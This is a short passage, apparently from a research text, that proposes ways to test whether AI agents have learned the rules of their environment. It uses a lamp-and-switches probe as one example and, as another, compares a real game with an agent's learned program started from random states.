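The probe would still be a useful test for such agents, and its definition already covers models that receive the new examples in their context. For example, after an agent has explored the switches, a researcher could add a bell that rings whenever the lamp is lit, show the agent the results for a few settings and ask about the others. An agent that has learned the rule should answer correctly for those settings too.

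Schema and Memento 3 also allow a more direct test. A researcher could start the real game and the agent's program from the same randomly chosen states, including ones the agent never visited, and compare what happens. This would expose errors in the program that the agent wouldn't find by following its own plans. Neither study reports this comparison.
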